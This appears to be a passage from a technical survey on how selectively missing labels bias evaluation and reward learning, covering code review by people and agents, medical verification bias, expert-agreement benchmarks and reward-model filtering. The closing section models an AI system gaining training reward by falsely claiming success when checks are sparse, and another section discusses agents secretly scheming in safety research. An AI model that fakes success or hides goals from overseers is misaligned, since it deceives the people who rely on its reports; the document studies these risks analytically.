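Yang and colleagues also tested whether AI could supply the missing reviews. They collected concerns that human reviewers had raised, removed the unfounded ones, and had three coding agents with access to the whole project review the same changes. The test covered 1,912 concerns from 446 pull requests. Two human judges counted a concern as recovered only if they could quote a passage in which the agent made the same point.

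OpenCode with DeepSeek-v4-pro recovered 3.9% of the concerns, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 recovered 3.2%, and Codex with GPT-5.5 recovered 1.3%. Together they found only 6.9%. Authors had acted on 71% of the missed concerns with a known outcome, so these were not just trivial complaints. Each agent ran only once, and stronger models have appeared since.

The agents also made mistakes. One instruction file referred to a folder that did not exist. A human reviewer had pointed this out, but OpenCode listed the folder structure as one of the file's strengths. If a project used a review like that in place of a missing human review, the resulting label would be wrong.

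However, the benchmark is itself selectively labelled. It contains a concern only if a person raised it, so it has nothing from the changes that people ignored and none of the faults that human reviewers overlooked. Let H be 1 if a human reviewer raised a given fault and A be 1 if the agent raises it. The benchmark estimates

P(A = 1 | H = 1),

the agent's success on faults that people found. The agent's success on all faults is P(A = 1), and the two are equal only if people and agents notice faults independently of each other.

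An agent's score on the faults that people flagged seems unlikely to match its success on all faults, because people and AI reviewers commented on different things. Formatting and structure made up 19% of AI reviewers' comments and 3% of people's. Missing content made up 5% of AI reviewers' comments and 25% of people's. An agent that found many real faults that people had overlooked would get no credit for them, so its score could be well below its success on all faults.

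The test also has no human score for comparison. About a third of the concerns were that something was missing from the file, and two careful reviewers could easily think of different omissions, so a second person might recover far less than 100% of the concerns. Still, Yang and colleagues cite a benchmark of ordinary code review on which single tools recovered 20–32% of concerns. The tasks and scoring differ, but a gap that large suggests these agents really were worse at reviewing instructions than at reviewing code.

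### Risk, size and difficulty

Some categories of change, such as security, seem to get extra attention. Siddiq and colleagues searched the agent-written pull requests for terms such as "vulnerability" and "password", read the 2,598 matches and confirmed 1,293 as security changes. These drew an average of 2.5 comments, compared with 1.0 for other changes. The median time to close was 3.9 hours for security changes and about 7 minutes for the others. Maintainers merged 61.5% of the security changes they closed and 77.3% of the others they closed.

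If reviewers concentrate on changes that look risky, the changes they review will tend to be worse than the rest, and their approval rate will understate the quality of the code as a whole. In the running example, reviewers instead avoid hard tasks, so the measured accuracy is too high. A team that doesn't know which kind of change its reviewers favor can't tell whether its estimate is too high or too low.

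The security changes were also much larger, averaging 5,301 changed lines against 1,556 for the others. Siddiq and colleagues therefore grouped the changes by whether their descriptions were short, medium or long, as a rough stand-in for size. Security changes with short or medium descriptions were about as likely to be merged as other changes with descriptions of the same length. Among changes with long descriptions, maintainers merged 53% of security changes and 60% of others, and the security changes took about three times as long to close. Size therefore explains much of the difference in merge rates and may explain part of the difference in comments. These figures measure the average attention changes received, not the share that went unreviewed.

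The evidence on size comes mainly from reviewers' own accounts. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 47% said the changes they had to review were too large at least half the time, and many more respondents thought this had become more common than thought it had become less common. Interviewees blamed size and volume for shallow or skipped reviews. But the survey found no clear increase in how often colleagues merged a change before the respondent could review it. Larger changes may therefore be getting less thorough reviews more often than no review.

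In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners what made them more likely to postpone or skip reviewing an AI-written change. A vague or generic description was the most common answer, at 65%, while 51% chose very large changes that the author had not broken into parts and 46% chose unfamiliar code that came without an explanation. These are self-reported habits, and a postponed review may still happen.

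Reviewers in the same survey seem to intend closer scrutiny of riskier changes. Another question asked how willing they would be to accept a change without asking for more explanation if it had passed its automatic tests. For human-written changes, 86% were willing to do so for low-risk cleanup and only 8% for code that handles logins or security. For AI-written changes, the figures were 74% and 5%. The low figures mean that reviewers would ask more questions about security code, not that they would avoid reviewing it.

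None of these seven studies measures difficulty directly. A security change can be a simple library update, and a large change can be a routine renaming of variables in hundreds of files. Unfamiliar code without an explanation comes closest to being hard to check, but the survey didn't measure how often reviewers skip it in practice. A direct test would need experts to rate the difficulty of a random sample of changes, including unreviewed ones, without knowing which were reviewed.

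## Expert labels: who is tested, and which questions experts can settle

Reviewers seem to look harder at code changes that appear risky, and doctors choose whom to test in a similar way. The definitive test for a serious disease is often invasive or expensive, so doctors mostly order it for patients who already look ill. As a result, the labels are concentrated among the cases that look worst.

### Verification bias

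Suppose a hospital wants to measure the sensitivity and specificity of a quick test for a disease. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients the test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears. Measuring either requires knowing who is ill, which the hospital learns only from the definitive examination. If doctors examine mainly the patients the quick test flagged, both figures will be wrong. Medical researchers call this *verification bias*. The standard correction is named after Begg and Greenes, who analysed the problem in 1983 in *Assessment of Diagnostic Tests When Disease Verification Is Subject to Selection Bias*.

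In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 are ill. A test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% flags 80 of the ill patients and 90 of the 900 healthy ones. Doctors examine all 170 flagged patients, plus a random 10% of the 830 who tested negative.

| Quick test | Patients | Examined | Found ill | Found healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 170 | 170 | 80 | 90 |
| Negative | 830 | 83 | 2 | 81 |
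| All | 1,000 | 253 | 82 | 171 |

Among the examined patients, the test flagged 80 of the 82 who were ill and cleared 81 of the 171 who were healthy, so the hospital would report a sensitivity of 97.6% and a specificity of 47.4%. The test's true sensitivity is 80% and its true specificity is 90%.

The correction treats the examined patients in each row as a sample of everyone in that row. Doctors found 2 ill patients among the 83 they examined with a negative result, so the 830 negatives should include about 830 × 2/83 = 20 ill patients and 810 healthy ones. The sensitivity is then 80 / (80 + 20) = 80%, and the specificity is 810 / (810 + 90) = 90%. In symbols, with T for the result of the quick test and R = 1 for patients who were examined:

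sensitivity = P(T = +) · P(ill | T = +, R = 1) / [P(T = +) · P(ill | T = +, R = 1) + P(T = −) · P(ill | T = −, R = 1)]

The correction works if, among patients with the same test result, whether doctors examine someone is unrelated to whether that person is ill. The labels are then missing at random, with the test result as the recorded feature. The correction also needs overlap, since a hospital that examined no patients with negative results would have no labels to scale up for that group.

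Doctors rarely choose at random which negatives to examine, though. Suppose they still examine 83 but are good at spotting illness, so the 83 include 10 of the 20 ill patients who tested negative. Scaling up now gives 100 missed patients instead of 20, and a corrected sensitivity of 44%. The uncorrected figure, 80 out of 90 or 89%, is much closer to the true 80%. The correction still improves the specificity, from 45% to 89%. So the same correction can improve one figure while making the other worse, and the table of examined patients doesn't show that this has happened.

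The corrected sensitivity is also imprecise, because it depends on two ill patients among the 83. If by chance there had been one, the estimate would have been 89%, and with four it would have been 67%.

The same arithmetic applies to an AI monitor that flags suspicious outputs, if reviewers check every flagged output and few of the others. The share of flags that are justified needs no correction, but the estimate of the share of bad outputs that the monitor catches depends almost entirely on how reviewers chose which unflagged outputs to check.

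### A label that is missing and a target the input can't reveal

Verification bias distorts the measured quality of an existing test. Selective testing can do more damage when developers train a model on the results, as *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) showed with heart patients. Doctors confirm acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction in blood flow to the heart, by threading a catheter to the heart's arteries. The researchers wanted to predict it from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a quick recording of the heart's electrical activity.

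The study's main dataset, from the emergency department of an American teaching hospital, had 2,437 visits that led to catheterisation within ten days and 65,854 that led to neither catheterisation nor a stress test. Doctors had clearly picked out the sicker patients, since 49.7% of the catheterised group had a major cardiac event within 30 days, compared with 12.7% of the untested group. But the untested group was so much larger that it had about seven times as many events.

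The team fine-tuned three ECG models on the catheterised patients to predict who would get a stent or bypass surgery. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5. Among catheterised patients, the models scored 0.740 to 0.770. Nobody knows which untested patients had blocked arteries, so for them the team checked the models' predictions against cardiac events in the next 30 days. The models scored 0.381 to 0.478, which means the untested patients they rated as higher risk tended to have fewer cardiac events.

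Schubert and colleagues explain the reversal by saying that only part of the disease shows on an ECG. Some heart attacks leave characteristic patterns. Unstable angina, in which the heart is short of blood but the blood test for heart damage stays negative, can occur with a normal ECG. Doctors can still suspect it from the patient's symptoms, which the model isn't given.

An invented example shows how this reverses a ranking. Suppose 1,000 patients have a normal ECG and 1,000 have an abnormal one. In each group, 100 patients have disease that no ECG can show, and another 300 in the abnormal group have disease that does show. Doctors test 90% of patients with an abnormal ECG. Among patients with a normal ECG, they test 80% of those with disease, because their symptoms are worrying, and 5% of the rest.

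| ECG | Ill, all patients | Ill, tested patients | Ill, untested patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 80 of 125 (64%) | 20 of 875 (2%) |
| Abnormal | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 360 of 900 (40%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |

A model trained on the tested patients would learn that a normal ECG indicates higher risk than an abnormal one, which is true of those patients but badly wrong for the untested ones.

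If doctors had tested everybody, the hidden disease would have done little harm, because the model would still have ranked abnormal ECGs above normal ones, even though it couldn't have predicted the hidden disease. If all disease had shown on the ECG and testing had depended only on the ECG, selective testing wouldn't have reversed the ranking either. The reversal in the team's simulation also required both hidden disease and selective testing. When testing was fully targeted, the model fell below chance once hidden disease made up roughly 35–40% of all cases.

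The two ingredients also need different remedies. A hospital can fill in a missing label by testing the patient, but extra labels won't help a model detect unstable angina from a normal ECG. The model needs other inputs, such as symptoms and blood results, or a narrower target. In the simulation with 70% of cases hidden, giving more weight to tested patients whose ECGs resembled those of untested patients left the AUROC at 0.378. Weighting patients by their true chance of being tested, accounting for symptoms, raised it to 0.638. Training only on disease visible on the ECG raised it by the same amount, but that model's probabilities were less accurate because they left out the hidden cases.

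Schubert and colleagues then tried narrower targets on real patients. They trained models on a Chinese dataset of 18,909 people whose arteries had all been examined, and applied them to the untested American patients. Models trained to detect types of heart attack scored 0.680 to 0.709 on predicting later cardiac events. A model trained on the broad diagnosis scored 0.517, and one trained on unstable angina scored 0.310.

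The last figure may have another cause. The diagnoses in the Chinese data don't overlap, so every heart attack counted as a negative example of unstable angina during training. A model could learn from this to give low scores to ECGs with signs of a heart attack. The unstable-angina model was already below chance for cardiac events among the catheterised Americans, at 0.402. That explanation doesn't apply to the three models trained on stents and surgery, but for those models the outcome changed along with the patients. Surgeons may avoid operating on frail people, for instance, who are also more likely to die. The simulation shows that selective testing can reverse a ranking, and the hospital data are consistent with that explanation but don't rule out the others.

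Code review could produce the same pattern. If reviewers open a harmless-looking change mainly when a user has reported a bug, the harmless-looking changes in the review log will be faulty more often than such changes usually are. A model trained on the reviewed code without the bug reports could learn to overestimate the chance that harmless-looking code is faulty.

### Using experts' agreement as the label

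Weighting can't help with patients whom doctors never test, because there are no similar tested patients to weight. But if doctors consistently decline to test a certain kind of patient, that is some evidence that those patients are well. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to a child-abuse hotline, where call workers decide which reports a social worker should investigate. Risk models already in use predict whether the authorities will remove the child from the home. Removal is only one sign that the child was in danger, and outcomes exist only for reports that someone investigated.

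Usually only one worker had judged each call, so the team couldn't measure agreement directly. They trained a model to predict the workers' decisions, then estimated how much each worker's past decisions influenced each prediction. When a confident prediction drew on the decisions of many workers, they inferred that the workers would agree and used the predicted decision as the label. For the other calls, they used the observed outcome. The model trained on these labels was more precise on high-risk cases that the removal records did not capture.

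The method works only if experts who agree are likely to be right. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that experts may also agree because they share a mistaken belief or a bias, and that the data alone can't rule this out. Anyone who builds an AI benchmark from expert opinion makes the same assumption.

### Dropping the questions that experts dispute

Disputed questions have no agreed answer to mark a model against, so benchmark builders often remove them, much as HelpSteer3 dropped pairs that divided its annotators. The remaining labels are more reliable, but a model's score on them may not predict how well it does on the questions that experts found hard to settle.

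In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) recorded what each step of this filtering removed. Their benchmark tests whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in response to 45 prompts, and recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

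The team checked each researcher's preference between two proposals against the scores of the two researchers who had taken no part in that researcher's discussion. The preferences matched the scores 53% of the time before discussion and 49% after, both close to the 50% expected by chance, so discussion alone didn't help. But when researchers said after discussion that they felt strongly confident, agreement was 68%, though this covered only 65 of the 353 comparisons. Requiring a gap of at least two points between the scores raised that agreement to 83%, but cut the number of pairs from 58 to 18.

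To get more pairs, Baig and colleagues also compared proposals written for different prompts. The benchmark has 92 pairs drawn from 50 of the 135 proposals, so most of the proposals don't appear in it. The team estimates that experienced researchers would agree with its labels 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

The filter used one researcher's confidence and scores, without checking whether others agreed about that pair. The 77% is therefore a fairer estimate than it would be if the filter had removed every disputed pair. But it covers only pairs that one researcher found clear-cut, so it is weak evidence of how well researchers judge proposals in general.

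Agreement also isn't the same as accuracy. Suppose that every pair has a right answer and that each researcher finds it with probability q, independently of the others. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

P(agree) = q² + (1 − q)²

Agreement of 77% then implies that q is about 0.87, so about 13% of the labels are wrong and a perfect judge would match only 87% of them. If researchers tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement overstates their accuracy, and the formula no longer gives a usable answer.

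Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the models that Baig and colleagues tested, at 60%. Nearly all the others scored within the range expected from guessing. Under the formula's assumptions, and if the model's mistakes are unrelated to the researchers', a model that scores 60% picks the better proposal about 64% of the time. The lowest score was about 41%, but with 92 pairs each score has an error margin of about ten points either way, so a score that far below chance could be luck. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, so doing well on those tests doesn't seem to make a model good at this one.

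Some of the models' failures came from how they compared proposals that answered the same prompt. They tended to prefer the one that answered it more directly, though they were instructed not to. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different prompts, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the 18 same-prompt pairs right. Removing the prompt improved the models' accuracy on same-prompt pairs by 17 percentage points. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with human researchers.

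A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models wrote little and couldn't search the web. With more time, the researchers might have settled more of the pairs that the filter removed. Transcripts of the discussions partly support this. Misreadings, confusing text and ignorance of earlier work accounted for 32% of the disagreements, and more careful reading could fix many of those. Another 23% came from different expectations about how well a technique would work, which an experiment might resolve. In another 21%, the researchers gave different weight to importance, novelty and practicality, which reading or testing couldn't settle. Even when experts can't agree on the best proposal, they may be able to rule out some of the worst.

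### When experts agree and are wrong

Filtering on agreement can't catch an error that all the experts share. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, argue that such errors are a serious danger in AI safety research. They criticize a popular plan to use AI agents for a growing share of the research needed to make the next, more capable agents safe.

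They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks reliably, such as whether a picture shows a bus, even though it is hard to write down what makes it a picture of a bus. The difficult tasks are the fuzzy ones on which human judgement is also "systematically flawed". For these, more labels from more experts would repeat the same mistake.

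One such task is deciding how much a safety test reveals. Developers can't release a powerful AI system into a dangerous situation to see whether it behaves, so they measure substitutes, such as its honesty in a test, and somebody has to judge how far the results apply to the real situation. Another is combining evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each giving evidence that the next agent isn't scheming, meaning that it isn't secretly pursuing a goal. Suppose the agent is equally likely to be harmless or scheming at the start, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the agent is harmless. If the papers are independent, the odds become 2¹⁰ to 1, and the agent is harmless with a probability of 99.9%. If all ten rest on the same untested assumption, they may provide little more evidence than one paper, and the probability is closer to 67%. The 99.9% figure could therefore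 be far too high even if every paper is correct.

Human researchers make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be harder to find in AI-written research, mainly because of how developers train the agents. Training that rewards work human judges approve of removes only the errors those judges notice. Agents may also make kinds of mistakes that reviewers have no practice spotting. And agents trained the same way are likely to make the same errors, so agreement between them is weak evidence that they are right.

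Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing methods would solve this. Developers could train agents on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over, but they would have no reliable labels to check whether it did. They could also break a hard question into smaller ones for people to judge, but some of those would still need the same kind of judgement, and no current method properly combines answers whose errors are correlated.

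Baig and colleagues cite this argument among their reasons for building *TASTE*, and their results partly answer it. Some fuzzy judgements become more consistent when researchers discuss them and report their confidence, and many disagreements had ordinary causes. But a high score wouldn't answer the main worry, because a model that matched the researchers perfectly would also reproduce any flaw they all share.

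A stronger reply is that fields full of flawed judgement have often corrected themselves. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, which most nineteenth-century physicists wrongly believed carried light waves. An experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led physicists to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues accept that fields often correct themselves, but answer that safety research may not get the chance to do so, because the evidence that a safety assessment was wrong could be the harm done by the system it cleared.

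The disagreement is then about whether smaller failures would show up first. Bowkis and colleagues concede that misbehaviour in today's models is often easy to catch, since the intention may appear in a model's written reasoning. If that remains true as models improve, developers will get their corrections in time. To study the question before then, Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks with known answers, such as questions that specialists can settle and other people can't. Non-specialists would supervise an agent on those questions, and the specialists' answers would show which errors the non-specialists missed.

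## What the gaps do to measured accuracy and learned rewards

Skipped answers, unreviewed code and untested patients all bias an average by the formula given earlier, Cov(R, y) / P(R = 1). For a model trained on the labels, the damage depends on why the labels are missing, and it can persist even when the model does well on its tests.

### The error of an average

The formula comes from writing the average over labelled cases as E[Ry] / E[R], since Ry equals y for labelled cases and 0 for the rest, and E[R] is the same as P(R = 1). Subtracting the true average gives

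E[Ry] / E[R] − E[y] = (E[Ry] − E[R] E[y]) / E[R] = Cov(R, y) / E[R]

In the running example, 74% of the tasks are labelled, 86% are answered correctly, and 69.9% are both. The covariance between being labelled and being answered correctly is 0.699 − 0.74 × 0.86 = 0.0626. Dividing this by 0.74 gives 0.085, which is the 8.5-point difference between the reported accuracy of 94.5% and the true accuracy of 86%.

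Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, rewrote this error as a product of three factors. If f is the share of cases with a label, ρ is the correlation between R and y, and SD(y) is the standard deviation of y, then

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × SD(y)

Here f is 0.74, ρ is about 0.41 and SD(y) is about 0.35, so the error is 0.41 × 0.59 × 0.35 = 0.085. The formula holds regardless of how cases were chosen for labelling, as long as the recorded labels are correct. But the team can't calculate ρ from its labelled cases, because R is 1 for all of them.

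If the team collected 7,400 labels from 10,000 tasks in the same way, all three factors would be unchanged and the reported accuracy would still be 94.5%, but the usual 95% margin of error would shrink from 1.6 points to 0.5. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox. He also gives the size of a random sample that would have the same typical error. For a large population, it is about f / ((1 − f)ρ²), which is 17 in this example. Either 740 or 7,400 labels collected this way are therefore about as informative about accuracy as 17 randomly chosen answers.

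When f is small, even a tiny correlation matters. Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between voting for Donald Trump and reporting a voting preference in a large 2016 survey. With that correlation, responses from 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, would be about as accurate as a random sample of about 400. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys of Covid vaccination in India in 2021. One had a median of 25,000 respondents and overstated the vaccination rate by 37 points on average. The other had 2,700 respondents and overstated it by 14.

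Labelling a larger share of the cases doesn't necessarily help either. If the reviewers in the running example also label the 80 easy tasks they had skipped, f rises to 0.82, but measured accuracy is still 94.5% (775 of the 820 labelled answers are right). The correlation rises to 0.52 because labelling now follows difficulty even more closely. If the reviewers had instead labelled 80 hard tasks chosen at random from the unlabelled ones, measured accuracy would have fallen to about 90%.

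### What a model learns from labelled cases

A trained model learns how the label depends on the features x, and it can only learn this from labelled cases. By Bayes' rule,

odds(y = 1 | x, R = 1) = odds(y = 1 | x) × P(R = 1 | x, y = 1) / P(R = 1 | x, y = 0)

The fraction at the end compares how often right and wrong answers with the same features get a label. If labelling depends only on x, the fraction is 1 and the labelled data keep the true relation between features and label. On the easy tasks it is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, so labelled easy answers are right 95% of the time, the same as all easy answers. On the hard tasks it is 0.15 / 0.05 = 3, so the true odds of 1 to 1 become 3 to 1, and the model learns that the system gets 75% of hard tasks right instead of 50%.

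Even when the fraction is 1 throughout, a model can make mistakes on tasks for which it has few labels. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of conciseness, which people want more in summaries than in creative writing. If nearly all the labelled pairs are summaries, a reward model may learn to prefer short answers and then apply that preference to stories too.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar show that, under some further assumptions, the data can still determine preferences between texts nobody has compared. The main requirement is that the labelled pairs include every combination of the features that people's preferences depend on. If professional questions nearly always get formal answers, the labels contain little evidence about how much people would like informal answers to those questions. Labelling some pairs with the missing combination would fix that. More labels on hard tasks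 from the same reviewers would leave the odds at 3 to 1.

### The Bradley–Terry model

In terms of the gap between two responses' scores, d = r(A) − r(B), the Bradley–Terry model introduced earlier reads

P(A preferred) = F(d), where F(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

The log-odds of preferring A are then d. A gap of 1 means 73% of annotators prefer A, and a gap of 3 means 95% do. The same probabilities result if each annotator perceives the true gap plus noise from a logistic distribution, and picks A whenever the total is positive. Only gaps matter, because adding a constant to every score changes none of the probabilities.

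Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences most probable, by minimising the sum of −log F(r(preferred) − r(other)). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the fitted difference r(A) − r(B) approaches the log-odds of A winning among the recorded verdicts. A filter that removes B's wins more often than A's therefore increases this difference.

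### Dropping pairs that feel too close

Suppose annotators leave out a pair whenever the gap they perceive, noise included, is between −1 and 1. For a pair with a true gap of 1, they record a win for A when the noise is above 0, with probability F(0) = 0.5, and a win for B when the noise is below −2, with probability F(−2) = 0.1192. They leave out the other 38% of verdicts. The fitted gap is log(0.5 / 0.1192) = 1.43, so the reward model predicts that 81% of annotators prefer A, when the true share is 73%.

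The stretching is proportionally greater for small gaps. A true gap of 0.5 becomes 0.73, a gap of 2 becomes 2.74 and a gap of 3 becomes 3.89. As a result, no set of scores can fit all the recorded comparisons. If the true gaps between A and B and between B and C are both 1, comparisons within those two pairs together imply that A is 2.87 better than C, while direct comparisons of A and C imply 2.74, so the reward model's scores have to be a compromise between the two.

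This calculation uses Rao and Kupper's 1967 model of ties. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) applies the model to the opposite policy, in which annotators must always choose and pick at random when two responses feel equal. Under that policy, A would win 69% of the time in the same example, and the fitted gap would be 0.80. Dropping close pairs therefore exaggerates the difference between responses, while making annotators guess understates it.

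Davidson published another model of ties in 1970, under which dropping ties does no harm. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* explains that under this model, the log-odds among pairs that are not ties are exactly the Bradley–Terry gap. For a single pair, both models can fit the same numbers of wins, losses and ties but give different gaps.

Whether 1.43 is correct for all the annotators depends on which way they lean when they drop a pair. It would be correct if 81% of the dropped verdicts leaned towards A, but in the example with logistic noise, only 61% do. A team could measure the lean by asking annotators which response they would pick if they had to choose.

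### Keeping only unanimous verdicts

A stricter agreement filter keeps a pair only if three annotators all prefer the same response. If each annotator independently prefers A with probability p, all three choose A with probability p³ and all three choose B with probability (1 − p)³. Among the pairs that survive, the log-odds are

log(p³ / (1 − p)³) = 3 log(p / (1 − p)) = 3d

so the filter exactly triples every gap. A response that 73% of annotators prefer looks like one that 95% prefer.

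The filter also changes the mix of pairs. A pair survives with probability p³ + (1 − p)³, which is 25% for evenly matched responses and 86% for pairs where 95% of annotators would agree. Close pairs therefore have much less influence on training.

Teams filter this way to get more reliable labels. Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*, trained a reward model for grammar correction only on pairs where three AI judges agreed. But a model trained only on unanimous verdicts cannot learn that people would dispute some of them.

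The exact tripling assumes that the annotators vote independently. If all three always voted alike, every pair would be kept and the gaps would be correct. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average correlation of about 0.21 between the errors of AI judges. If votes on the same pair had that correlation, a true gap of 1 would become 2.1 under the beta-binomial, a standard model of correlated votes.

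Majority voting also inflates the gaps, even though it discards no pairs. With three independent annotators, a gap of 1 becomes 1.53. Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) prove in *How many labelers do you have?* that in an idealised model the inflation grows roughly with the square root of the number of annotators. The fitted model still ranks cases in the right order, but its probabilities are too extreme. However, majority labels are more robust when the assumed model of annotators is wrong.

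An experiment in *Diverging Preferences* fits this prediction. The researchers trained one Bradley–Terry model on aggregated MultiPref labels and another on each annotator's label. On held-out pairs where no annotator opposed the majority, the first model gave its preferred response an average 79% chance of winning, and the second gave 67%. On pairs that most annotators had called ties, the figures were 66% and 58%. Aggregation made the model more confident, even where most annotators saw no difference, but these averages don't show which model's probabilities were more accurate.

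If every reward gap triples, the ranking of responses stays the same. But reinforcement learning usually weighs the reward against a penalty for straying from a reference model, so tripling the reward has the same effect as cutting that penalty to a third. The distortion is worse if the filters differ by topic. If general prompts need three unanimous annotators and coding prompts need only one, the same true gap becomes three times as large in the learned reward on general prompts as on coding prompts.

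### What each default outcome does

The same 260 missing labels in the running example lead to very different results depending on how the team treats them:

| Treatment of unlabelled answers | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 95.0% | 50.0% | 86.0% | |
| Drop them | 95.0% | 75.0% | 94.5% | +8.5 |
| Count them as passes | 95.5% | 97.5% | 95.9% | +9.9 |
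| Count them as failures | 85.5% | 7.5% | 69.9% | −16.1 |
| Fill in the rate for labelled tasks of the same difficulty | 95.0% | 75.0% | 91.0% | +5.0 |

Dropping unlabelled cases makes measured accuracy too high here, but accuracy can come out too low when reviewers concentrate on risky code changes. Counting missing labels as passes can never make it too low. In this example, that default makes the system look more reliable on hard tasks than on easy ones, because 180 of the 200 hard tasks count as passes without being checked. A model trained on those labels would learn the reversed order. But the default would be exactly right if reviewers had found and labelled every wrong answer, so it suits projects where they reliably do.

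Counting missing labels as failures never overstates accuracy, but here it greatly understates accuracy on hard tasks. In the ImplicitRM experiments, Wang and colleagues simulated users who reacted to only some of the responses they liked, and trained a reward model that treated every response without a reaction as a failure. On three datasets, its scores explained 12%, 15% and 55% of the variation in the true preferences. A model trained with their correction explained 31%, 52% and 79%. On one of these datasets, the gap between the two models was about 65 percentage points when users reacted to 10% of the responses they liked, and about 10 points when they reacted to 90%.

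Filling in missing labels with a model's predictions gives the smallest error in the table, because it restores the hard tasks to their proper share. It still assumes that the unlabelled hard tasks have the same 75% accuracy as the labelled ones. The result also depends on whether the team fills in probabilities or verdicts. "Right" is the more likely verdict for both kinds of task, so a model that fills in the most likely verdict would mark all 260 unlabelled answers as right, and measured accuracy would again be 95.9%.

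A team could instead ask another language model to judge each unlabelled answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports, from two large collections of multiple-choice results, that language models tend to make the same mistakes, and that this tendency is stronger among more accurate models. The judge may therefore accept many of the system's wrong answers because it would have given them too, which would again make the measured accuracy too high.

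### Why a held-out test looks fine

Developers usually check a model on labelled cases kept out of training. Suppose the team sets aside a random fifth of its 740 labels as a test set. About 94.5% of the answers in the test set will be right, as will about 75% of its answers to hard tasks. A model that predicts 75% for hard tasks will seem well calibrated, because the test set has the same excess of right answers as the training set.

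If which cases get labelled depends only on their features, the test labels are correct for each kind of case, but hard cases are as scarce in the test set as in training. A test set made from a fifth of the labels would include about four hard tasks, too few to show whether the model extrapolates badly.

Agreement filters also make the test easier. Suppose half of all pairs are evenly matched and 95% of annotators would agree on the other half. The best possible reward model matches a single annotator's verdict 72.5% of the time. Tested only on unanimous verdicts from three annotators, the same model scores 89%, mostly because few evenly matched pairs pass the filter. Benchmarks for reward models use such filters too. *Omni-Reward* (2025) removed 15% of its samples because the annotators could not agree on a preferred output.

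Accuracy on pairs can also miss a distorted reward scale, since it depends only on which response scores higher. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a growing share of training pairs. The average reward gap halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong for one model and 33% for another, but accuracy did not fall in proportion. Gaps that are too large are just as hard to detect from accuracy.

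Testing a model on more than the labelled cases can expose the problem. In a 2018 paper, De-Arteaga and colleagues built a partly simulated version of the child-abuse hotline data, in which workers correctly screened out the safe calls. A model trained only on investigated calls ranked cases poorly over part of its range, but the poor ranking appeared only when the test included calls that workers had confidently screened out. On the real data, adding such calls to the test made little difference, probably because workers had confidently screened out very few.

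In *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012) collected missing labels directly by asking users of Yahoo's internet radio service to each rate ten songs chosen at random from a list of 1,000. Ratings of four or five stars were many times rarer for these songs than for the songs the same users had chosen to rate. In a survey, 94% of users said they very often rated songs they loved, compared with 37% for songs they felt neutral about.

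The team then trained models on the ratings users had volunteered and tested them on ratings of randomly selected songs. Models that accounted for which songs people choose to rate predicted those ratings better than models that did not. When someone had rated the same song in both settings, the two ratings usually agreed closely, so the difference between the two sets of ratings came mostly from which songs people had chosen to rate.

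## What training does with cases nobody checks

In most of the examples so far, the AI system's behaviour is fixed. But training makes rewarded behaviour more common, and that can include false claims of success that nobody checked.

### When a false claim pays

Suppose a system can either work honestly on a task or claim success without doing the work. Honest work succeeds with probability h. It earns 1 point when it succeeds and 0 when it fails, because the system then admits the failure. A false claim earns 1 point if nobody checks it and 0 if somebody does. If reviewers check a share c of claims at random and never make mistakes, a false claim earns 1 − c on average. Training therefore favours false claims whenever

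1 − c > h, or equivalently c < 1 − h

Checking 5% of claims is enough to remove the advantage of false claims on tasks with h = 0.95, but on tasks with h = 0.3 a developer would have to check 70%. In Duma and colleagues' data, people reviewed 16% of agent-written changes. If a developer checked claims at that rate, false claims would keep their advantage on every task with h below 0.84.

The system can also attempt the task honestly and make a false claim only if it fails. Admitting failure earns 0 and a false claim earns 1 − c, so the false claim earns more at any checking rate below 100%, however easy the task is.

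Deducting P points for each caught false claim helps with both problems. A false claim then earns 1 − c − cP points on average, so skipping the work earns more than doing it only when c < (1 − h) / (1 + P), and covering up a failure earns more than admitting it only when c < 1 / (1 + P).

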